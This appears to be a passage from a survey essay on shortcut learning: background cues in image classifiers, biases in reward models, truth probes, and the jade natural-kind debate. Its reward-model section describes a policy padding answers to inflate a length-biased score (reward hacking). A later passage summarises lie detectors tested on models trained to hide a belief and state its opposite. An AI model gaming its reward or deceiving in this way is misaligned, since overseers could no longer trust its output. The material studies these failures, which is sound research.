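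Sarridis and colleagues also attribute gains of up to 25 points to curation alone, meaning the selection of better image-caption pairs. The 25-point figure comes from UrbanCars, where models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7 per cent and models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1. But the models probably differed in other ways too. A single paper introduced both DFNDR-2B and the MobileCLIP2 family, so many of the models behind the higher average are likely to be MobileCLIP2.

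Curation helped less in other comparisons. Models trained on filtered DataComp did no better on UrbanCars than models trained on unfiltered CommonPool of the same nominal size, although they did far better on CelebA. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated set, averaged only 49.7 per cent, less than those trained on unfiltered CommonCrawl. Curators usually select pictures that match their captions, which can keep many pictures of objects in their usual surroundings, such as a pickup on a farm. Selecting pictures that show objects outside their usual surroundings might help more.

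Some models did well on every benchmark. One version of SigLIP scored 83.1 per cent on ImageNet, 89.2 per cent in its worst group on CelebA and 86.4 per cent on UrbanCars. Another model scored almost the same on ImageNet, 83.0 per cent, but only 31.2 per cent on UrbanCars. A developer comparing the two by average accuracy would see almost no sign of this difference in robustness.

### CounterAnimal and what its gap measures

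UrbanCars consists of artificial composites, but Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from ordinary photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They removed unclear pictures, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, on the rest. For each animal, they kept the background with the highest accuracy as the "easy" group and the one with the lowest as the "hard" group, provided the accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. The dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognized 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 per cent of those on grass, and 87.8 per cent of vultures against the sky but 41.8 per cent of those in trees.

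Other models lost accuracy in the hard group too. In the table, B, L and bigG are CLIP models of increasing size, and the last column is the error rate in the hard group divided by the error rate in the easy group.

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Fall | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
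| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models and better data reduce the problem but that more data alone doesn't. They report that this also holds under a measure that adjusts for overall accuracy. But the ratio in the last column hardly changes, because the bigG model makes about half as many errors as the B model in both groups of photographs. Its error rate on the hard photographs is still almost twice its rate on the others. We would expect this if larger models had become better at recognizing animals in general, with little change in whatever makes the hard photographs hard.

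This seems to contradict Sarridis and colleagues, who found that data size helped more than model size, but the two studies cover different ranges. Wang and colleagues mostly compared training sets of 400 million pairs or more, while much of the gain from CommonPool came at smaller sizes. They also measured the difference between two average accuracies, which tends to shrink as errors become rarer.

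Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on ImageNet often lost less accuracy than CLIP models, contrary to CLIP's reputation for robustness. But they chose the hard photographs using CLIP's mistakes, and ImageNet models don't make all the same mistakes. The selection therefore favours the ImageNet models, so the comparison can't show which kind relies more on backgrounds overall.

### The reply from COVAR

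In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (November 2025) challenged the assumption that the hard photographs are hard because of their backgrounds. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, blocks one group at a time inside CLIP, and measures how much the picture's similarity to the caption falls. They counted an error as background-driven if the important patches lay mostly outside the object. For the other errors, they used a language model to assess whether the right and wrong animals look alike.

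CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.23 per cent of the errors in the easy group and 7.26 per cent in the hard group. By that count, background errors affected about 2.0 per cent of the easy photographs and 3.4 per cent of the hard ones, which explains roughly a tenth of the 14.5-point gap. About 60 per cent of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The easy and hard photographs also differed in other ways, such as the poses of the flamingos.

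The size of the gap in CounterAnimal is therefore a poor measure of how much models rely on backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) still treats the gap as evidence that CLIP uses the background, which may be true.

However, the reply probably undercounts the background's influence, because the background can also cause confusions between similar animals. Suppose a jaguar's body adds 0.20 to the image's similarity with both the "jaguar" and the "cheetah" caption, and open grassland adds 0.02 to "cheetah" only. Nearly all the similarity to "cheetah" comes from the animal, so the method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although the grassland caused the error.

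Agarwal and colleagues' own intervention supports this reading. They built a collection called COVAR, using an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 different backgrounds, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by 23.8 points on average. It barely fell for chimpanzees and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. Some of the average loss may come from flaws in the editing or from very odd scenes, but the classes with almost no loss show that editing alone doesn't ruin a picture. CLIP often labeled other objects on railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train".

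COVAR also varies the size and viewpoint of the object. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy a lot but did not much change the share of background-driven errors. Shrinking the object also lowered accuracy, and it roughly doubled that share. This makes sense because a small object leaves more room for the background and provides less detail.

The comparison of 18 models in COVAR reports the source of errors separately from average error. On pictures with new backgrounds, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 was right 47.9 per cent of the time, and 14.0 per cent of its errors were background-driven. The best model, a much larger ViT-H trained on the curated DFN-5B dataset, was right 65.2 per cent of the time, and 15.9 per cent of its errors were background-driven. The larger model therefore made background-driven errors on fewer pictures (about 5.5 per cent, against 7.3), mainly because it made fewer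 errors overall.

### New inputs and new cues

Pretraining can also replace reliance on one surface cue with reliance on another. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual cues, but much worse when a caption was ambiguous or a picture contained writing. The word "crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine. Larger versions of CLIP were more robust to spurious cues, which gives the argument from scale some support. But a linear classifier with numbered categories can't confuse two meanings of a word, so CLIP's use of language introduces a weakness that linear classifiers don't have.

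Multimodal language models answer questions about pictures in words, so the text of the question is another possible cue. The background also affected early models of this kind. On CounterAnimal, with only 20 possible answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 40.1 per cent on the easy group to 30.1 per cent on the hard group. This drop was smaller than for most CLIP models, but LLaVA's accuracy on the easy group was already much lower than theirs.

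*To See or To Please* (2026) tested whether nine such models use the picture at all, for instance by replacing it with a black one. The models had similar ordinary accuracies, between 66.9 and 75.8 per cent, but relied on shortcuts to different degrees. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was one of the less accurate models, at 68.1 per cent, but its shortcut rate on the black-picture test was 14.2 per cent, far below that of other models its size. Pixtral-12B had the highest shortcut rate on a test with conflicting input, at 54.2 per cent. The study classified 18.6 per cent of 9,000 cases as language shortcuts. Another 28.1 per cent showed a different failure from ignoring the picture, in which the model detected that the picture was blank but answered anyway.

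Descriptions that accompany pictures are usually accurate, so a model can rely on them until it gets a false one. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) pairs pictures of strange scenes with confident descriptions of the ordinary scenes one would expect instead, and uses true and irrelevant descriptions as controls. The models tested include Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2.5. A correction method, S2VA, improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 in six additional settings, which suggests that a recent model still has room to improve. But a score for how easily false text misled each model explained only 16 per cent of the variation in how much S2VA helped, and there were only six models, so the test can't yet predict which models need the correction.

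Some cues would be hard to guess in advance. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to rank a collection of pictures by how well they match a word, then checks which features are unusually common near the top. When AIMv2, a vision model from Apple, ranked faces by the word "good", it tended to place smiling ones higher. For the word "person", the share of smiling faces near the top was 12.3 percentage points higher than in the whole collection for AIMv2, but 8.7 points lower for one of the CLIP models. Of the 15 such associations that could be checked on a second collection of faces, all except the CLIP model's lower ranking of smiling faces had the same direction, so most of them come from the model and not just from one set of pictures.

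Classifiers built on models trained without captions can also rely on surface cues. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, trained a linear classifier to tell freight cars from passenger cars using features from DINOv3, which learned from images without captions. They then edited one feature of a picture at a time and recorded which edits changed the classifier's answer. One edit that did so altered the view down a receding railway track, which doesn't determine whether a car is for freight or passengers. The classifier's average accuracy across the groups defined by car and track was already 96.4 per cent, and one round of counterfactual knowledge distillation raised it to 97.2 per cent, removing about a fifth of the remaining errors.

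## Classifiers of good answers and true statements

Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a cow, so they can recognize a cow on a beach as an exception and label it correctly. They find it much harder to tell whether a long answer is good or an unfamiliar statement is true. Developers nevertheless train classifiers for both categories. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and a truth probe uses a language model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones.

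### Learning a score from comparisons

To train a reward model, developers collect comparisons in which a person has read two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, $r(x, y)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

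$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose. As with ERM, any feature that predicts the choice can lower the loss.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of answers, and in each pair one answer is 100 words longer than the other. People prefer whichever answer explains more, which is the longer one in 700 pairs. A reward model that scores answers only by length, adding $a$ for every 100 words, minimizes its loss when $\sigma(a) = 0.7$, which gives $a = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. Its average loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every answer the same score. A model that could measure how much each answer explains would be right about all 1,000 pairs, but length is much easier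 to extract from the text.

### Length, agreement and style

Researchers have known about the length cue for years. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs of a language model with an ordinary reward model and found a strong correlation between score and length. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, found a correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The reward model scored the longest answer highest for 30.8 per cent of prompts. *PIKA* concludes that length isn't the dominant factor, which seems right, but the reward model still picked the longest answer more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance.

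Neither correlation shows how much of the preference for length is a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore holds correctness fixed. For each question, it compares a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a verbose correct answer, which average 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. A reward model can favour detail and still pass this test, as long as verbosity doesn't lead it to prefer an incorrect answer.

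The evidence on style is clearer. RM-Bench is a benchmark of answer pairs with three levels of difficulty. The better answer has the more elaborate style at the easy level, the styles match at the normal level, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style at the hard level. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) compared 13 reward models on RM-Bench, including their own, PRISM.

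| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM (Qwen2, 7B) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama-3.1, 8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM (Llama-3.1, 8B) | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| PRISM (Llama-3.1, 8B) | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% |

At the hard level, ten of the 13 models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. These are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

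Ye and colleagues also found that the scores of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model correlated with tone and with sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). Sycophancy can in turn be linked to length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. Penalizing length in such a setting might therefore encourage agreement.

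### What optimization does to a cue

Developers use the reward model to train a language model, called the policy. They usually maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is often the policy's own starting point. The ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the length-based score above and $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of an answer over one that is 100 words shorter by $(7/3)^5$, or about 69.

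In the original comparisons, length predicted preference because explaining more took more words. The policy can lengthen an answer without improving it, for example by repeating itself. The more it pads its answers, the less their length indicates how much they explain. The score is also unreliable for length differences much larger than those in the comparisons, none of which exceeded 100 words. An answer with 1,000 words of padding gains 8.5 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 99.98 per cent chance that people will prefer it.

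An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained it four times at each penalty strength.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of response | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
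| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both to change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and suggest that it happens because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models give higher scores to answers that sound confident. That fits the rise in confidence, but the rise is small, and the fall in accuracy may have a simpler cause, such as shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning.

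They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts reliance to another cue or removes too much, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof keeps the test answers and the reward model the same and changes only the reference model. The trained policy then produces different answers, and the same correction succeeds with one reference model and fails with another. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to measure both quality and the other cues in the answers that policies produce before and after the correction. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports all of these measurements.

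### Invariant and causal reward models

PRISM, the method that Ye and colleagues published in October 2025, targets several cues at once. Like invariant risk minimization, it looks for a rule that stays the same when the cues change, but it uses measurements of the cues in place of environments. It has three steps:

1. Measure features $\Phi_j$ of each answer. These include its length, the variety of its vocabulary, and ratings by GPT-4o of its sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness.
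2. For each pair, compute a similarity $K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\big(-\|\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l)\|^2/\omega_j^2\big)$, where the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1 and $\omega_j$ sets the scale for each feature. $K$ is 1 if the answers match on every feature and close to 0 if they differ greatly.
3. Train the reward model on the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2,$$

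with the first term averaged over the pairs and the correlations computed within each batch of examples.

The first term requires a wider gap between the scores when two answers look alike, which gives such pairs more weight. The effect is slight with the paper's settings, because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. If the chosen answer leads by 0.5 points, a $K$ of 1 increases the pair's influence on the scores by only about 6 per cent. The second term penalizes correlation between the scores and the features. This is risky when the feature is helpfulness, because helpfulness is close to what people want a reward model to measure.

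PRISM scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, another benchmark. The next best method scored 87.0, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same base scored 84.7. PRISM averaged 71.0 per cent on RM-Bench, against 70.1 for the runner-up. The paper gives no error bars, so the leads over the runners-up could be due to chance. Language models trained with PRISM also won more comparisons than those trained with three other reward models, without writing unusually long answers.

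Ye and colleagues report that PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. Yet PRISM picked the better answer in only 46.9 per cent of the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The correlation over a whole collection can also be low when a model still relies on a cue to compare answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested an older correction that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. It lowered the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original preference for longer ones.

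Other repairs start from a causal graph in which some attributes of an answer determine its quality and others only accompany it. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides these repairs into those that weaken the spurious link and those that strengthen the causal one. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), does both by editing answers. A language model improves or damages one relevant attribute, such as factual accuracy, to create pairs that differ in quality. It also creates pairs that differ only in spurious attributes, which the reward model learns to treat as equally good. CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), splits the internal representation of an answer into causal and non-causal factors and filters out the non-causal ones. *Beyond Reward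 Hacking* (2025) adds a causal penalty when training the reward model and reports better results than with a plain length penalty.

All these methods require deciding which attributes are causal. The comparisons alone are not enough to determine this, because detail might make answers better or merely accompany better ones. Crome leaves much of this decision to the language model that edits the answers, so any bias in how that model rates quality can pass into the reward model.

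### Contrast-consistent search

A truth probe uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence, instead of human preferences. Each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, produces 4,096 activations for each word or word fragment. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France."

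*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way to do without the labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word was used.
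3. Find weights that minimize the average, over all the questions, of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first part of the loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalizes answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. A probe with "true" and "false" swapped has the same loss, so someone still has to determine which of its answers means "true".

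Many other features have the same consistency. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 if the question mentions a river, and do the reverse if it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, although it has nothing to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss in this way, and argues that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. In one of its experiments, the prompt contained a text to classify, such as a film review, and the opinion of a character called Alice about the answer. The probes tended to recover Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer. Her opinion is also consistent, since if she thinks the review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative.

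*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the problem as a hidden assumption. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, their wording, and CCS relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

### Negated sentences

If Alice is often wrong in the training data, a classifier that fits the labels can't be relying on her opinion alone, but it may still use other cues. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some early supervised probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements that place a city in a country. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements such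 as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

An AUC near 0 suggests that the probes relied on a shortcut, such as checking whether the city and the country belong together. That rule is right about every sentence without "not" and wrong about every sentence with it. Probes that could not distinguish true statements from false ones would have had an AUC of 0.5.

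*Truth is Universal* (2024) explains the pattern with two directions in the activations. One separates true from false whatever the wording, and the other reverses when the sentence contains "not". Both separate true from false in affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those can learn a mixture of the two. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction that reverses accounts for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in layer 7, compared with 10 per cent for the general one. The two are about equal in layer 12, and the general direction accounts for more in the middle layers. Probes from those middle layers did generalize to negated sentences.

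The failure therefore seems to come from how researchers trained the probes and where they placed them. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that training on statements together with their opposites improved generalization. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on negated statements and found that the new probes separated true from false just as well as before. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. But it sets a low threshold for successful generalization, counting any AUC above 0.5, which is chance level.

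### How far probes generalize

The strongest evidence for a general truth probe comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

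The same probes almost completely failed on two further tests, with an AUC of about 0.55. In the first, a test of sycophancy, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer, and counted a switch as a lie. Some switches may not be lies, since an expert's opinion is a reason to change one's mind. In the second, each statement followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe for literal truth would score near 0 on this test, and a probe for following the instruction would score near 1, so these probes tracked neither.

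A probe trained on all these kinds of data did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions exist side by side, and that a probe trained on one kind of data finds a mixture of the two. This is consistent with older results. According to *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, beat simpler methods by nearly 20 percentage points on that set but failed to generalize to others. Ying and colleagues report that training on more than 40 varied data sets gave much better transfer in the same study. As with classifiers of photographs, though, a probe's success on the kinds of data it was trained on is weak evidence that it will work on a new kind.

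Haller and colleagues tested whether a model's internal representations still contain the information needed to separate true statements from false ones when the text is unusual. They altered statements with typos, unusual word order or translation, and trained new probes on the altered versions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUC on simple statements started at 0.96 or more and fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Similar declines appeared in four model families, even for questions that the model normally answered correctly. A failure to transfer can't explain the declines, because each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of text. Heavy typos may make some statements hard to read, but that wouldn't explain the declines from translation.

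### True, widely believed or stated confidently

A probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia" could be tracking truth, popular belief or how natural the sentence sounds. To find out which, we have to test the probe on statements that these three would classify differently.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Stated confidently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is definitely in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
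| The Great Wall of China is definitely visible from the Moon. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Venus definitely takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun. | Yes | No | Yes |
| I'm not sure, but I think Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | No |

A probe for truth should accept the first, third and fourth claims. The same design works for reward models if the test compares a hedged correct answer with a confident wrong one. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes the worry that probes may pick up commonly held beliefs, and adds the further complication that truth directions are sensitive to context.

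Some experiments already distinguish truth from properties that correlate with it. *The Geometry of Truth* trained probes to predict how probable a text was, regardless of whether it was true. These probes separated true from false statements well on Spanish-English translations, where the correlation between probability and truth was 0.95, but did worse than chance on data where probable statements tended to be false. Ordinary truth probes must therefore use something besides probability.

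Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step calculations, and in layer 25 it also separated true from false statements about cities, with an average AUC of 0.96. Popular belief can't explain what the probe learned from the calculations, because hardly anyone has an opinion about most sums, but the probe might have learned whether a statement matches what the language model itself would have written. Truth was much harder to read from the activations when the calculations had two or three operations. The probes also had trouble with counting. One trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82.

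It is harder to rule out that a classifier has learned "what experts would call true" instead of "true". If experts supply the labels, both the correct and the mistaken labels in the training set fit this category, much as a classifier trained on excavation reports would learn how archaeologists use the word "jade". Calculations and formal proofs avoid this problem because a computer can check them without an expert, but they cover only a small part of what people want to know.

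A lie detector needs to track what the model believes, even if the belief is false. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then used 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite, and checked the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On these models, the two activation probes and a third detector based on output probabilities were much less accurate. The fourth, which judges the written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were readable in that reasoning.

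## When a category has no single hidden cause

Where a classifier's boundary should fall can depend on what people want the classifier for. A lie detector and a truth probe, for example, should respond differently to a false statement that the speaker believes. Purpose also matters when classifying stones such as jade, which has two compositions. Most work on shortcuts assumes that the boundary should follow the category's hidden cause. That assumption is easy to apply to a disease with one known cause, but harder to apply to jade or to categories with no known hidden cause.

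### Which properties are important

Hidden structure usually matters most, but not always, because, as Putnam wrote, "importance is an interest-relative notion". In a laboratory "water" may mean pure H₂O, while on the shore of Lake Michigan it means whatever is in the lake, including impurities. Hacking quotes a later example of Putnam's about iron, which in nature is a mixture of isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic masses). Putnam said that whether a sample of just one isotope is the same substance as ordinary iron may depend on our interests. A blacksmith would treat the two samples alike, but a nuclear physicist might not.

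Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. He argued that XYZ isn't water, because its structure differs from that of the samples we call water. But he also thought that if both liquids had been plentiful on Earth, it would have been correct to say that there are two kinds of water, as there are two kinds of jade. And if the local samples had a great many hidden structures, structure would become irrelevant and superficial characteristics would determine what counts as water. He noted that some diseases have turned out to be only a cluster of symptoms, whereas tuberculosis has a common cause. A classifier that identifies a disease of the first sort by its symptoms isn't taking a shortcut, because there is no hidden cause that a better rule could use.

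Which property matters depends on a person's interests, but whether two samples share that property is a matter of fact, so a classification can still be wrong. Someone who cares about density, for example, has to group white jadeite with green jadeite, regardless of how they look.

### How Chinese users named the Burmese stone

Historical records contradict Putnam's claim that the Chinese do not recognize a difference between jadeite and nephrite. According to Barnes, a little Burmese jade reached China after its discovery in the thirteenth century, but substantial supplies came only in the eighteenth. In a 2011 essay, republished as Lotus Gemology's *From Baoshi to Fei Cui* (2026), the historian Sun Laichen traced the names people gave it. Written records begin around 1475, and one of the earliest names is *lüyu*, or green *yù*. Writers tried about ten names over the next 170 years or so.

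In 1719 Ni Tui, a historian in Yunnan, called the stone *fei cui*, which means kingfisher. He listed it among the *baoshi*, a class of gems that included rubies and sapphires but normally excluded jade. In 1793 the scholar Ji Yun recalled that people had not considered the stone jade when he was young, and complained that it now cost far more than "genuine jade" from Xinjiang. By 1887 the official gazetteer of Tengyue, the border town that handled the trade, listed all gems under the heading *yù*.

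Chinese users noticed a difference between the stones, and some thought it mattered. But they also had a reason to group them together. *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* explains that they traditionally defined jade by its "virtues", such as a fine texture, toughness, translucency and the ability to take a high polish, all of which Burmese jadeite has.

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte made this history into an argument against Putnam. As Levy explains in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a 2004 review of LaPorte's book of the same name, the argument goes roughly as follows:

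1. For thousands of years, the Chinese word for jade referred only to nephrite.
2. Chinese carvers then met jadeite and immediately realized that it was a different mineral.
3. If a shared hidden structure settled what the word applied to, they should have refused to call the new stone jade.
4. After a period of uncertainty, they called it jade anyway, and they made no mistake.
5. So the hidden structure didn't settle the matter, and speakers had to make a decision.

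LaPorte concludes that such words are vague until science investigates them. Scientists discover the facts about composition, but those facts leave several acceptable ways to make a word precise. In his example, people first used "topaz" for a yellow stone and extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure, but they kept "ruby" for red stones and excluded stones of the same mineral in other colours. Some decisions would still have been unacceptable, since biologists could have classified whales as fish but not as rodents.

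Levy objects that if the Chinese mark the difference between the two stones, the shared name proves little, just as calling koalas "bears" doesn't show that we think they are bears. It is also doubtful that the carvers extended *yù* to a new kind of thing. The word also covers many other carving stones, and writers were already using it for the Burmese stone around 1475, so it may always have been that broad. The history shows that people can knowingly keep one name for two structures, but it is weaker evidence that they faced the choice LaPorte describes. His comparison of topaz and ruby doesn't depend on Chinese history and seems more convincing.

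Hacking stresses that the two meanings of "jade" depended on accidents, including a printer's error and the looting of a palace. In his history of the word, which *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* quotes, he traces the name "nephrite" to the Swedish geologist Axel von Cronstedt in 1758, well before Werner used it, and writes that mineralogists "probably, but not certainly" had samples by then. Hacking denies that Putnam ever believed in essences and contrasts him with Saul Kripke, whose similar theory of names does involve them: "essence for Kripke, and interest for Putnam". On that reading, carvers who grouped stones by toughness and polish are a problem for Kripke's followers but not much of one for Putnam.

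Longy draws a third conclusion, that we need two notions of natural kind, one scientific and one common. If "jade" meant any stone that fits a certain description, a new material that fitted it would be jade, but speakers hesitate to call such a material jade. So the word still behaves like the name of a natural kind, and the category is useful in many inferences and explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) says that jade is not a natural kind, because the word covers two minerals. The disagreement is partly about what the term "natural kind" is for.

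Splitting jade into jadeite and nephrite still doesn't produce two pure categories. Lotus Gemology's *Burmese Jade* (2000) explains that the material gemmologists have called jadeite since 1863 is a rock containing varying amounts of the minerals jadeite, omphacite and kosmochlor. Nobody can measure the proportions in a whole piece without damaging it, so the Chinese gem trade went back to the name *fei cui*. Anyone who wants to draw the boundary by composition must still decide how small a difference counts.

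### Two markets and two labels

Whether a feature is a surface cue can depend entirely on the label. In an invented example, two markets each have 1,000 stones. Half the stones in each market look like jade, and the dealers sell all of these as jade. The other half are plain marble, which looks different. Of the stones that look like jade, 80 per cent are jadeite in the first market and 30 per cent in the second, and the rest are nephrite.

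| | Looks like jade | Sinks at density 3.2 | Sold as jade | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jadeite | Yes | Yes | Yes | 400 | 150 |
| Nephrite | Yes | No | Yes | 100 | 350 |
| Marble | No | No | No | 500 | 500 |

Suppose the label is "sinks in a liquid of density 3.2". A stone that looks like jade sinks with probability 0.8 in the first market and 0.3 in the second, so the best rule based on appearance answers "sinks" for such stones in the first market and "floats" in the second. Since no single rule is optimal in both, appearance doesn't give an invariant predictor. The share of floating stones that look like jade also differs, from 17 per cent in the first market to 41 per cent in the second. Appearance is spurious for this label, and a classifier should use a density reading instead.

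If the label for the same stones is instead "sold as jade", every stone that looks like jade has this label in both markets, so a rule based on appearance is invariant and makes no errors. The unstable feature is now whether the stone sinks. A stone that floats has a 17 per cent chance of being sold as jade in the first market and a 41 per cent chance in the second. An invariance method would keep appearance, and nothing in the data would lead it to separate jadeite from nephrite.

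Both cases use the same environments and method, and the target changed because somebody wrote a different label. A developer who wants the two minerals kept apart has to label them separately, because invariance can only help find features that reliably predict the chosen label.

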